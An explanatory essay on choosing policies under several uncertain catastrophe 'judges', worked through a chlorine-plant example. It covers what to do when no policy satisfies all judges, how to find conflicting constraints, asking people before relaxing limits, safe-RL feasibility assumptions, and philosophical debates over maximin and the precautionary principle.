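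The operator could set a similar budget for judges by limiting how often the correct judge can change during the year. With the twelve monthly judges described earlier, the risk is 0.02 if the judge never changes and 0.24 if it can change every month. If the law can change at most once a year, the operator can allow one switch, which gives a risk of 0.04.

The operator could also limit the weight on each judge. Suppose δ = 0.03 and the operator requires the average risk to stay within it for every weight on B up to some ceiling. With a ceiling of 0.75, the operator can use the river every time and earn a reward of 10. With a ceiling of 0.9, the best policy uses the river about 81% of the time and earns 9.25. With a ceiling of 1, it earns 9, as before. The ceiling of 0.9 earns 0.25 more than the ceiling of 1 because it lets the risk under B rise to 0.0325. For the valves, maintenance records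 can show how much protection a budget gives. There are no such records for the weights on A and B, so the operator can calculate how much a lower ceiling earns but not how likely it is to be too low.

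## What happens when no policy satisfies every judge?

If no policy satisfies every judge, the operator has to loosen the tolerance, drop a judge, or give up the task. Telling the agent to stop doesn't solve the problem, because stopping is itself a policy and so fails at least one judge. Before choosing, the operator can compute the lowest achievable risk and find the smallest group of judges that conflict.

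### A judge that marks delay

Suppose the town relies on the plant for the disinfectant in its drinking water. If surplus chlorine builds up, the plant has to shut down and the town loses its clean water. The operator adds judge C, which marks any year that judge A marks and any year in which the town loses its clean water this way.

A build-up shuts the plant down in 1% of years with the river or the stack, and in 3.5% of years with the tank, where stored chlorine leaves less room for more. If a shutdown never coincides with injuries, C's risks are 0 + 0.01 = 0.01 for the river, 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05 for the stack and 0.025 + 0.035 = 0.06 for the tank. C marks everything A marks, so only B and C now determine which policies pass.

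If the agent uses the river with probability x and the stack otherwise, then

risk under B = 0.04x

risk under C = 0.01x + 0.05(1 − x) = 0.05 − 0.04x

B sets a maximum for x, the use of the river, and C sets a minimum. With δ = 0.03, the maximum is 0.75 and the minimum is 0.5, so any x between them passes. With δ = 0.02, the maximum is 0.5 and the minimum is 0.75, so no x passes. The risks under B and C are equal at x = 0.625, where each is 0.025.

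Including the tank in the lottery doesn't help. With equal weights on B and C, the river and the stack each have an average risk of 0.025, and the tank has 0.0425. No lottery can average less than 0.025, so the lowest achievable risk δ* has risen from 0.02 to 0.025.

The loss in reward doesn't show how close the judges are to ruling out every policy. The operator wants to use the river as much as B allows, and C only forbids using it too little. Adding C therefore doesn't reduce the reward at δ = 0.025, but no policy passes at any lower tolerance.

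### How conflicts arise

In the simplest conflict, acting has a risk of a under one judge and waiting has a risk of d under another, with no other risks. The best lottery acts with probability d/(a + d), and the lowest achievable risk is

δ* = a · d / (a + d)

If one judge marks every history in which the agent acts as catastrophic, and the other marks every history in which it waits, δ* is ½. If the two risks are a = 0.1 and d = 0.02, δ* is about 0.017. δ* is always below the smaller of the two risks, so the conflict is serious only when acting and waiting are both dangerous.

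It is common for no policy to satisfy every judge when other people react to the agent. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh, 2026) describes a car merging into a busy lane. An aggressive merge may provoke another driver to block the car, while hesitation may lead others to speed up and close the gap.

Judges that differ only in where they set a threshold cannot conflict in this way, because a policy that passes the strictest judge passes them all. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (2025) makes the same point about limits whose exact values are unknown. Judges B and C conflict because they flag different kinds of harm.

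Small disagreements between judges are also harmless if the policy passes with enough margin. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026) describes a constraint that shifts by a bounded amount, and a policy with enough margin to satisfy every shifted version. Similarly, a policy that passes one judge with 0.01 to spare also passes a second judge if the second marks at most an extra 1% of the years the policy produces.

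Whether any policy satisfies every judge also depends on how the operator builds the set of judges. According to *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (2026), learning constraints from data may itself make them more likely to be impossible to satisfy together. A set built from safe demonstrations avoids this problem because every demonstrated policy passes every judge in it, but a handwritten list doesn't guarantee that any policy will pass them all.

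Sometimes the conflict comes only from the method of calculation. With only judges A and B and δ = 0.02, the stepwise method described earlier finds no policy that passes, although the even coin toss does. Forbidding lotteries has a similar effect. With all three judges, the best single policy is the river, which has a worst-judge risk of 0.04, compared with 0.025 when lotteries are allowed.

### Finding the judges that conflict

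At δ = 0.02, the operator can satisfy A and B with the coin toss, and A and C with the river. Only B and C conflict. Engineers call a pair like B and C an irreducible infeasible set, which means that no solution satisfies all the constraints in the set, but removing any one of them makes a solution possible. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026) uses the term irreducible infeasible subsystem.

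That paper lists several ways to find one, including the deletion filter, which removes constraints one at a time and tests what is left. For the plant it works as follows:

1. Remove A. B and C still conflict, so A stays out.
2. Remove B. The river satisfies C, so B goes back.
3. Remove C. The stack satisfies B, so C goes back.

This requires running the linear program once per judge. The least favourable weights are consistent with the result, since they put ½ on B, ½ on C and nothing on A.

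Checking judges in pairs can miss a conflict among the whole set. Suppose there are three policies and three judges, and each judge assigns a risk of 0.06 to a different policy and no risk to the other two. For any two judges, the agent can choose the policy that only the third considers risky, which both judges assign zero risk. For all three judges, the best the agent can do is choose each policy a third of the time, which every judge assigns a risk of 0.02. If the tolerance is 0.01, no policy satisfies all three.

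There may also be several conflicts at once. *FastDiagP* (2023) uses the standard remedy of finding a hitting set, a set of constraints that includes at least one from every conflict. If B conflicts with C, and C conflicts with a fourth judge D, the operator can remove C alone, or both B and D. The operator needs other grounds for choosing between these options.

### Asking instead of guessing

An agent shouldn't remove a judge just because that would let it proceed. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) studies a robot that needs a person's permission to relax a constraint. The person has asked it to turn off a switch in an unfamiliar building. One route would dirty a carpet, while others require moving a box and opening a door.

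The robot divides the features of the building into three groups. Free features are ones it knows it may change, such as its own position. Locked features are ones it knows it must not change, and unknown features are the rest. The robot treats unknown features as locked until the person says otherwise.

On its own, this rule would allow the robot to stand still forever. Zhang and colleagues therefore also require the robot to reach its goal, measured by how often it is expected to occupy the goal states. A policy counts as safe only if it meets both requirements, and at the start there may be no such policy. The robot asks about one unknown feature at a time until it finds a safe policy or proves that none exists, and it tries to ask as few questions as possible on average.

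In one example, there are two routes to the switch, and both cross carpet 1. The upper route also crosses carpet 2, and the lower route also crosses carpet 3. A fourth carpet lies on neither route, so asking about it is pointless.

The irreducible infeasible sets are {carpet 1} and {carpets 2 and 3}, because locking either set blocks both routes. The robot's two possible conclusions then become two set-cover problems, in which one has to pick items so that every set in a list contains at least one of them:

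- A safe policy exists if every irreducible infeasible set contains a carpet known to be free.
- No safe policy exists if every route contains a carpet known to be locked.

The robot can't choose the answers, so it doesn't know in advance which list it can cover. Suppose carpet 1 is free with probability 0.5, and carpets 2 and 3 are each free with probability 0.6. Under the best plan, the robot asks about carpet 1 first. If carpet 1 is locked, both routes are blocked and the robot stops after one question. If it is free, the robot asks about carpet 2, and about carpet 3 only if carpet 2 is locked. The average number of questions is 1 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.4) = 1.7.

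A simple heuristic instead picks the route most likely to be allowed and asks about whichever carpet on that route is most likely to be free. It starts with carpet 2 or 3 and needs 2.24 questions on average. Even if the first answer is favourable, it must still ask about carpet 1.

The paper's set-cover heuristic scores each carpet by adding two products. The first is the probability that the carpet is free times the share of uncovered infeasible sets that contain it. The second is the probability that it is locked times the share of unblocked routes that cross it. Carpet 1 scores 0.5 × ½ + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, and the others each score 0.6 × ½ + 0.4 × ½ = 0.5, so the robot correctly asks about carpet 1 first.

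The heuristic should be close to optimal when all the carpets are almost certainly free or all are almost certainly locked, but it has no such guarantee when the probabilities vary from carpet to carpet. If carpet 1 is free with probability 0.9 and the others with probability 0.1, there is probably no safe policy. The heuristic still starts with carpet 1 and needs 2.71 questions on average. A more elaborate version, which also estimates how likely each conclusion is, starts with carpets 2 and 3 and needs 2.09 questions on average.

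Zhang and colleagues tested both versions on a six-by-six grid with random walls and 10, 12 or 14 carpets, using 200 random layouts for each setting. Both used nearly as few questions as the best possible plan and fewer than the simpler alternatives. With 14 carpets, computing the best possible question took about 41 seconds, and the heuristics were much faster. The more elaborate version came closer to the optimum but took slightly more computation.

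When the carpets were mostly free or mostly locked, some simpler rules did as well as the elaborate version, though a rule that did well in one range of probabilities could do badly in another. The elaborate version again did best on a larger grid with 40 carpets, where the robot had only five seconds to search for routes and infeasible sets.

An operator could apply the same method to doubtful judges by asking a regulator whether each one is valid. At the plant, rejecting either B or C would leave a policy that satisfies the remaining judges, and confirming both would prove that no policy satisfies every judge. If the regulator would reject B with probability 0.3 and C with probability 0.6, asking about C first takes 1.4 questions on average, and asking about B first takes 1.7. Asking about A would not help because A is not part of any conflict.

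The paper assumes that the answers are independent. This is less likely to be true of questions about judges than of questions about carpets, because a regulator who confirms one environmental rule will probably confirm others. The paper also assumes that the person answers correctly and that nothing changes while the robot asks.

### What each fallback gives up

For δ = 0.02, these are the results of several fallbacks at the plant:

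| Fallback | Policy | Risk under A | Risk under B | Risk under C | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop disposing of chlorine | Tank | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.06 | 3 |
| Accept the lowest achievable risk | River 62.5%, stack 37.5% | 0.015 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 8.5 |
| Remove B | River | 0 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 10 |
| Remove C | River 50%, stack 50% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 8 |
| Raise B's tolerance to 0.03 | River 75%, stack 25% | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 9 |

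Stopping is the worst of these under C, with three times the tolerated risk. It feels like doing nothing, but the chlorine stays in the tank and the town still needs water. Stopping produces a history like any other policy, and each judge may mark it. If every judge gave it a risk of at most δ, it would be a passing policy, and there would be no conflict to resolve. So if the operator has counted stopping among the policies and none passes, at least one judge must give stopping a risk above δ. (The objection that precaution leads to paralysis starts from the same clash.)

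*Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (Berdoz and Wattenhofer, 2024) describes a method for restricting an untrusted AI policymaker. The method uses a model of society to predict the results of each action, and allows only actions after which good outcomes are still likely to be achievable. If no action qualifies, the policymaker stops operating. Berdoz and Wattenhofer prove that, with high probability, society is not already in a destructive state when it stops.

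This requirement gives little guidance on what to do when no policy meets it. The paper's definition of safety restricts only the actions a policy takes, so a policy that never acts automatically counts as safe, even during a bank run or an epidemic. The paper also warns that if the model of society is inaccurate, the safeguard may refuse every action. The agent then stops because of the operator's ignorance, with no evidence that stopping is less dangerous than acting.

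A designer could instead write every judge so that it never marks a year as catastrophic if the agent stopped immediately. Some policy would then always pass, but only because the judges don't count the harm that stopping causes. Whether stopping is safe can also change during a task. For example, an agent can safely leave a reactor alone while it is cold, but abandoning it once it is hot may cause harm.

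Deferring to a mentor, as the pessimistic agent does when every plan's worst-case value is zero, passes the problem to someone else. A mentor with the same three options and the same doubts also can't get the worst-judge risk below 0.025. The mentor can help by having another option, such as sending the chlorine away by tanker, or by finding out which judge is correct. With that knowledge, the risk would be 0 under A or B and 0.01 under C. Asking about the conflicting judges offers the same benefit. Deferring and asking both take time, and the chlorine stays in the tank while the agent waits.

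Accepting the lowest achievable risk keeps all the judges and spreads the excess evenly. The river and stack risks under B and C always add up to 0.05, so the operator can only decide how to divide that total, and an even split gives 0.025 each. But this rule accepts any δ*, even ½, and it lets a new judge weaken the protection that existing judges provide. Adding C raised the permitted risk to the fish from 0.02 to 0.025. Somebody who wanted looser limits could add an extreme judge to get them. Setting a second, higher limit in advance would contain the problem, provided the agent may not operate above it without a new decision by people.

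Removing a judge restores the original tolerance for the others but leaves no limit on the risk under the one removed. If the removed judge turns out to be correct, the risk is twice the tolerance when that judge is B and one and a half times when it is C. An operator who chose by reward would remove B, since that raises the reward to 10. Loosening a judge's tolerance is less drastic. B's and C's tolerances must add up to at least 0.05, and raising only B's to 0.03 is just enough. In each case, someone has to defend the choice of which harm to tolerate more of, and the calculations above don't justify that choice.

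### Theorems that assume the problem away

Much of the theory of safe learning assumes that a passing policy exists. The usual assumption, Slater's condition, is stronger because it requires some policy to satisfy every constraint with room to spare. When the judges share a tolerance δ, this means that δ is greater than δ*, and the room to spare is δ − δ*.

In an ordinary constrained decision process, Slater's condition allows an algorithm to replace each limit with a penalty for exceeding it. With the right penalties, the best value of the penalized problem equals the best reward within the limits, a property called strong duality. For judges in one known environment, the linear program has this property as long as some policy satisfies every judge, but learning algorithms need a policy that satisfies every judge by some margin.

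*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) gives an algorithm that learns a nearly optimal policy with no violation, using a number of episodes bounded in proportion to 1/ζ², where ζ is the room. With δ = 0.03, adding judge C cuts the room from 0.01 to 0.005, which quadruples this bound. If the operator accepts small violations, the bound no longer depends on ζ.

Learning without ever breaking a limit requires even more. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) assumes that the learner already knows one policy with some margin, even if that policy earns little. At δ = 0.03, the operator could supply the lottery that uses the river 60% of the time. Its risks are 0.024 under B and 0.026 under C, so its margin is 0.004, close to the largest possible, 0.005.

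These assumptions are less useful when the environment is also uncertain. *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) requires Slater's condition in every possible environment. But according to *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025), strong duality may not hold even if a policy satisfies the constraints by a margin in all of them, because the set of achievable worst-case visit counts may not be convex. Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh give a related reason, which is that the worst environment for the reward may differ from the worst one for safety.

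*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which an agent earns reward in one state but must also spend enough time in another, without knowing how often its attempts to move there will succeed. For a required value of 1, the paper reports a gap of 21/22 between the constrained problem and the version that replaces the constraint with a penalty. But with the paper's numbers, no policy can guarantee more than about 0.22, so no policy meets the requirement.

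There is also a gap when the requirement can be met, but it is much smaller. If the required value is 0.1, the formulas give a best reward of about 1.73 for the constrained problem and 1.75 for the priced one. An agent can close this gap by making one random choice at the start. With probability 0.45 it tries to move at every opportunity, and otherwise it never moves. This meets the requirement and earns 1.75. The policies in the example cannot do this because they choose afresh at each step.

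In *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024) presented a method for this harder problem as the first guaranteed to find a nearly optimal policy, assuming that some policy passes. They later added an erratum saying that the main result is wrong, and that finding such a policy is NP-hard even for uncertainty sets that are rectangular for each state and action.

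Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, prove that a faster method finds a passing policy if the best policy passes with a known margin. Without the margin, they guarantee only that any violation is small. The hardness result suggests that the method's speed depends on their other assumptions, such as that one policy is best from every starting state in the problem the method solves.

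The method minimises the larger of the worst violation and a scaled-down cost, which also makes it a reasonable fallback when no policy satisfies every judge. If the cost is scaled down enough, the violation is always the larger term, so the best solution has the lowest achievable worst-case violation. For the three judges at δ = 0.02, it would select the lottery with a risk of 0.025.

An operator can also test whether any policy satisfies every judge instead of assuming that one does. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) notes that its feasibility assumption can be checked by first computing the policy with the highest probability of staying safe. The equivalent for judges is to compute δ* before optimizing for reward.

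When the environment has to be learned from data, the test may be inconclusive. The algorithm in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) can return "unresolved" instead of a policy. If the data are representative and some policy meets every limit with a chosen margin to spare, the algorithm returns a policy that meets the limits. "Unresolved" therefore doesn't prove that no policy passes, because the data may be unrepresentative or the passing policies may fall short of the margin. With all three judges and δ = 0.03, an operator who asked for a margin of 0.006 could get "unresolved" even though every lottery that uses the river between 50% and 75% of the time, and the stack otherwise, would pass.

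## Is the worst judge the right standard?

Choosing by the worst judge makes most sense when the operator has no grounds for weighting the judges, some outcomes are unacceptable, and the safe policy gives up little. Critics object that this rule lets remote possibilities decide everything, or forbids every option. Setting a tolerance above zero and choosing the judges carefully answer much of this criticism, but not all. Other rules lead to different choices at the plant, and each relies on its own assumption about the judges.

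### The argument for the worst case

The political philosopher John Rawls defended maximin only under certain conditions, and the philosopher Stephen Gardiner later built a principle of precaution on them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, Gardiner's version applies when:

- decision-makers cannot know the probabilities of the outcomes, or have only very insecure estimates
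- they care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees
- the options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes
- the outcomes under consideration are realistic

The oldest of these grounds is the lack of probabilities. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, quote the statistician Abraham Wald, who thought that minimising the worst loss was generally reasonable when the experimenter has no prior distribution or does not know it. This condition is easier to meet for judges than for most uncertainties, because the agent never sees a verdict that could teach it how to weight them.

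Unacceptable outcomes make a wrong guess about the judge more serious, but they do not by themselves justify using the worst case, because a Bayesian can also assign a catastrophe a very large loss. If B is correct and the operator always uses the river, the chance of killing the fish at least once in 25 years is 1 − 0.96²⁵, or about 64%. Mistakes about individual valves tend to average out when there are many, whereas a mistake about the judge repeats every year, and the operator may discover it only when the harm is permanent.

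The condition that the operator gives up little holds only in some cases. With judges A and B and δ = 0.02, the coin toss earns 8 and the river earns 10. The condition holds if the operator barely notices the difference, but not if the operator needs the extra 2 units to stay in business. It failed in the mostly safe worlds of the game that Aryal and colleagues tested, where the cautious agent gave up more than half of the available reward.

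These conditions make the argument persuasive but narrow. If avoiding a possible catastrophe requires giving up almost nothing, people with very different decision rules will all avoid it. They disagree when caution requires giving up a lot, and then one of the conditions is not met. Gardiner considers buying insurance an everyday case in which his principle matches our intuitions. *There is no core to precaution* (2009), a reply to him, disputes this and argues that several precautionary practices used in navigation, taken together, fit those intuitions better.

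In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), Lara Buchak argues that risk aversion is a better basis for precaution than aversion to unknown probabilities. On this view, people may give worse scenarios extra weight even when they know the probabilities. An operator could then think B has a 30% chance of being correct and still give B's judgment more than 30% of the weight in the choice. This supports giving the worst judge extra weight, but not necessarily all the weight.

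### Axioms for the worst case

Gilboa and Schmeidler ask which preferences amount to choosing by the worst case over a set of probabilities. They start from an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg with two urns of 100 balls each. One has 50 black and 50 red balls, and the other has black and red balls in unknown proportions. People tend not to care which colour they bet on, but they prefer the urn with known proportions.

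No single probability explains these choices, because they would imply that black and red each have a probability below ½ in the unknown urn, and the two must add up to 1. Someone who considers many possible proportions and assumes the worst one for each bet would choose this way.

The theory of expected utility normally includes an axiom called independence. If a person prefers option f to option g, they must still prefer f after mixing both with any third option h in the same proportions. Gilboa and Schmeidler replace this with certainty-independence, which applies only when h is constant, meaning that it gives the same result in every state of the world:

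f is better than g if and only if αf + (1 − α)h is better than αg + (1 − α)h, for every constant h and every α between 0 and 1

The plant example shows why they restrict h. The unknown state here is which judge, A or B, is correct. The river and the stack are equally bad, each with a worst-judge risk of 0.04. If the operator mixes each evenly with the stack, the river becomes the coin toss, with a worst-judge risk of 0.02, while the stack stays at 0.04. Full independence rules out this difference. If the operator instead mixes each evenly with the tank, which has a risk of 0.025 under both judges, both come to 0.0325 and remain equal. Mixing in the stack improves the river because the two fail under different judges, and a constant option such as the tank cannot provide this hedge.

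Gilboa and Schmeidler add an axiom of uncertainty aversion, under which a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either. The other axioms are standard ones, under which the person can rank all options consistently, very small changes in a mixture do not reverse a strict preference, and an option that does at least as well in every state is at least as good overall. They prove that preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when the person ranks options by their lowest expected utility over some closed, convex set of probability distributions. Unless the person is indifferent between all options, their preferences determine the set uniquely.

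The theorem places few limits on what the set contains. It could contain a single distribution, so an ordinary Bayesian also satisfies every axiom. The set gives worst-judge risk only if it includes every weighting of the judges, even those that put all the weight on one judge. The axioms therefore show that choosing by the worst judge is consistent, but the operator still needs a separate reason for refusing to rule out any of the weightings.

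### Remote possibilities

The economist John Harsanyi thought that maximin led to absurd decisions. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975), he describes someone in New York who can take a dull, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight the next day. The worst outcome of flying is death in a crash, so maximin requires the New York job, however unlikely a crash is and however much better the Chicago job would be. By the same reasoning, nobody could ever cross a street. Harsanyi called it extremely irrational to let dangers determine everything, however unlikely they are.

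Worst-judge risk does not have this consequence, because it first finds the probability of catastrophe under each judge and then takes the highest. Although everybody agrees that a fatal crash is a catastrophe, the traveller may fly if the probability of one is within the tolerance.

The problem also arises with unlikely judges. Suppose the operator thinks B has only a one-in-a-million chance of being correct. If B stays in the set with A, and δ = 0.02, the only permitted policy is the even coin toss, as it would be if B's chance were one in two.

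The usual reply is that an implausible judge should not be in the set, just as Gardiner's realism condition excludes fanciful threats. But the operator then has to decide how plausible a judge must be to count, and this cut-off replaces weighting judges by probability. With a cut-off of 1%, a judge with a 1.1% chance of being correct restricts the policy as much as one with a 90% chance, while a judge with a 0.9% chance has no effect. An operator who can tell that a judge's chance is above 1% also has some knowledge of the probabilities.

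A defender can answer that sorting judges into plausible and implausible takes much less knowledge than giving each an exact weight. The cut-off for plausibility also need not be a probability. Bradley distinguishes the balance of evidence, which determines a probability, from the weight of evidence, which determines how much confidence that probability deserves. For example, consulting better weather models may make a forecast more trustworthy without changing the estimated chance of rain. An operator could likewise count judges as plausible only if they have substantial support, such as a statute or a body of expert opinion, and require less support when more is at stake.

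These answers show that a cut-off can be reasonable, but it is still a sharp line, and much of the caution depends on where the operator draws it.

Harsanyi also claimed that maximin gives reasonable advice only when its results are about as good as those of maximising expected utility. With judges A, B and C, the policy with the lowest worst-judge risk is among the best choices for a Bayesian who gives B and C a weight of ½ each and A none. His claim therefore challenges an operator who thinks A is the most likely to be correct. An operator with no view about the weights can reply that there is no trustworthy expected utility to compare with.

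### Does precaution forbid every option?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that a strong precautionary principle leads to paralysis. Such a principle requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive. But regulation carries such risks too, so the principle forbids both regulating and not regulating. Sunstein also argues that weaker versions, which only deny that uncertainty is a reason for inaction, are trivial because everyone already accepts them.

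The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the charge of paralysis assumes both that any risk, however small, triggers the principle and that acting and not acting are about equally risky. Both assumptions are unusual. Most versions of the principle apply only to severe dangers, and in many historical cases regulating did much less harm than failing to regulate.

With judges, the operator can calculate when Sunstein's criticism applies. For A, B and C, it applies when the tolerance is below 0.025, because no policy passes. If the tolerance is 0.04 or more, the operator can use the river every time, so the requirement changes nothing. Between 0.025 and 0.04, the requirement permits some policies but rules out the one with the highest reward.

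Sunstein's more lasting point is that precautions have dangers of their own. Worst-judge risk includes these dangers only if some judge counts them, as judge C does. But adding such judges makes it more likely that no policy passes.

### Peterson's incoherence theorems

In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson argued that the precautionary principle is incoherent because it contradicts other reasonable principles of choice. In *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, Stewart (2024) proves versions of Peterson's two theorems from weaker assumptions.

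One theorem concerns the principle that, of two options, the one more likely to lead to a catastrophe is unacceptable, and that both are acceptable if they are equally likely to lead to one. This conflicts with the idea that, other things being equal, an option improves when its worse outcomes become less likely. Suppose two policies each have a 0.02 risk of a gas leak. Under the first, a leak usually injures seventy people and occasionally injures 7,000. Under the second, it usually injures 7,000 and occasionally injures seventy. Either outcome counts as a catastrophe, so the principle makes the two policies equally acceptable, although the first is plainly better.

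An operator who ranks policies only by worst-judge risk has this problem, because a judge scores both kinds of leak the same. The operator can avoid it by using the tolerance only as a limit and choosing, among the policies that pass, the one that injures the fewest people.

The other theorem uses a weaker principle, which rejects any option that is sufficiently more likely to cause a catastrophe than the alternative, provided that the two catastrophes are comparable and neither is negligibly unlikely. This contradicts the assumption that at least one such option is acceptable, perhaps because it also makes a very good outcome more likely. In Stewart's version the contradiction is almost immediate, since the principle rules out every such option.

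Critics of Peterson's original theorem focused on its assumption about trades. Thomas Boyer-Kassem objected that the assumption puts fatal and non-fatal outcomes on a common scale, which a defender of precaution may reject. Daniel Steel argued that any answer to how much extra danger would exactly offset a given benefit is arbitrary. Stewart replies that his version needs only one acceptable trade, and doesn't require an exact offset or a common scale for all outcomes.

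The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports another reply, that Peterson assumes a complete list of outcomes, a complete ranking of them and knowledge of their relative likelihoods. According to this reply, ordinary risk management already works well under those conditions, and precaution is meant for cases where they don't hold. Stewart's version weakens this reply too, because it allows for options that people cannot rank and events whose likelihoods they cannot compare.

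A tolerance avoids the contradiction by allowing some trades and ruling out others. For A and B with δ = 0.03, the operator accepts an increase in the risk under B from 0.02 to 0.03 for one more unit of reward, but may not exceed 0.03 for any reward. This is coherent, but a critic can fairly ask why one unit justifies the first increase when a thousand units could not justify a further increase to 0.031.

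Stewart discusses a rule that puts trade-offs before precaution. It keeps only the options that are best under at least one permissible set of probabilities, then picks the one with the best worst case. Paul Bartha and his co-authors reverse the order. Their approach is to avoid catastrophe and then maximise expected utility, which is closer to setting a tolerance.

The order can matter. Suppose the judges are A and B, the only goal is to reduce risk, and the operator is not allowed to randomise. Under maximin, the operator chooses the tank, which has a worst-judge risk of 0.025. But for any weights on A and B, either the river or the stack has an average risk of at most 0.02, so the tank is never the best option. Applying trade-offs first therefore rules out the tank and leaves the river and the stack tied at a worst-judge risk of 0.04. If the operator is allowed to randomise, both rules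 select the coin toss.

### One extreme judge

The worst-judge risk is the highest risk under any judge, so a single judge can determine the choice. Suppose we add a judge D to A, B and C, and D counts any year in which chlorine enters the river as catastrophic. Under D, the risk is 1 for the river, 0 for the stack and 0.025 for the tank.

Without D in the set, the policy with the lowest worst-judge risk uses the river 62.5% of the time and the stack otherwise. Adding D cuts river use to about 5%. The risk under A rises from 0.015 to 0.038, and the risk under C from 0.025 to 0.048. If D is mistaken, adding it has more than doubled the chance of injuring people and nearly doubled the risk under C.

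The earlier test on agreed cases could exclude D, but a less extreme judge might pass the test and still change the policy a lot. This is a reason to consider rules that depend less on any one judge.

### Rival rules at the plant

The table shows how often the operator would use the river rather than the stack under each of four rules. In the third column, the list includes two extra copies of judge B. The majority rule accepts a policy if its risk is at most 0.02 under at least two-thirds of the judges, and the operator picks the accepted policy with the highest reward.

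| Rule | A, B and C | With two copies of B added | With D added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest worst-judge risk | 62.5% | 62.5% | 5% |
| Minimax regret | 50% | 50% | 4% |
| Equal weights | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Two-thirds majority | 100% | 50% | no policy passes |

Minimising the worst-judge risk assumes that any judge in the set might be correct and that a catastrophe is equally serious under each. Adding copies of a judge already in the set does not change the maximum risk.

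Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage suggested, counts only the risk that the operator could have avoided:

regret of π under J = (risk of π under J) − (lowest risk that J assigns to any policy)

The lowest risk is 0 under A and B, and 0.01 under C. The river's regrets are therefore 0, 0.04 and 0, and the stack's are 0.04, 0 and 0.04. Dividing the year's chances evenly between them gives a regret of 0.02 under every judge. The risk under C is then 0.03, compared with 0.025 for the policy that minimises worst-judge risk. Regret leaves out 0.01 of the risk under C because no policy could have avoided it.

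Whether that excuse is fair is disputed. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson describes a dying lake that iron acetate might save. Losing the lake counts as a loss of 12, and the chemical's harm to land animals counts as a loss of 5. Scientists disagree about whether the chemical would save the lake, or whether the lake will recover or die regardless. If the lake dies regardless, adding the chemical brings the total loss to 17, compared with 12 for doing nothing, so doing nothing is the maximin choice. Doing nothing has a maximum regret of 7, from losing a lake that the chemical would have saved, while adding the chemical has a maximum regret of 5, so adding it is the minimax regret choice. Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke favour minimax regret because it takes account of missed benefits. Hansson prefers maximin because he thinks precaution means avoiding the worst outcome.

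Regret also depends on options that nobody would choose. Suppose the plant could release all its chlorine into the river in January. This would prevent any build-up and injure no one, but it would kill the fish half the time. The lowest risk under C falls to 0, so regret under C now equals the full risk, and the minimax-regret policy uses the river 62.5% of the time. The January release is far too dangerous to use, yet adding it changes the choice between the other options. The policy with the lowest worst-judge risk stays the same.

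Weighting the judges equally means treating each as equally likely to be correct. The average risks under A, B and C are about 0.017 for the river, 0.03 for the stack and 0.037 for the tank, so the rule always uses the river. But the result depends on how people draw up the list. Adding two copies of B raises the river's average to 0.026 and lowers the stack's to 0.018, so the rule then always uses the stack. Averaging gives no protection against D either, because D's risk of 1 for the river outweighs the small risks under the others.

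Greg Bognar argues that maximizing expected utility with equal weights leads to the same choices as Gardiner's principle wherever that principle applies, and also covers other cases. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that assuming equal probabilities creates an illusion of control and gives catastrophes no special attention.

The majority rule assumes that the correct judge is probably among those the policy satisfies. With judges A, B and C, it accepts the river because A and C do. It would accept the river even if the fish were certain to die, since it ignores how badly a policy fails a judge. Copies of a judge can change the outcome by adding votes, and judges with shared blind spots may vote together without adding much evidence. With D added, a policy must satisfy three of the four judges, and no policy does at δ = 0.02.

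The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed using a weighted average of the best and worst cases. Applied to judges, his rule scores each policy by t times its lowest risk plus (1 − t) times its highest, and picks the policy with the lowest score. With A, B and C, any t below ½ leads to the same policy as the worst case, and any t above ½ leads to the river every time. t expresses the operator's optimism, and no fact about the judges determines it.

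One can also use the mixture as a limit. Bradley describes a proposal by Simon Dietz and Oliver Walker that insurers hold enough capital to keep a weighted average of the highest and lowest probabilities of ruin below a threshold. With t = ½ and δ = 0.02, the river would pass at the plant, because its lowest risk is 0 under A and its highest is 0.04 under B. But if B is correct, the fish still face a risk of 0.04.
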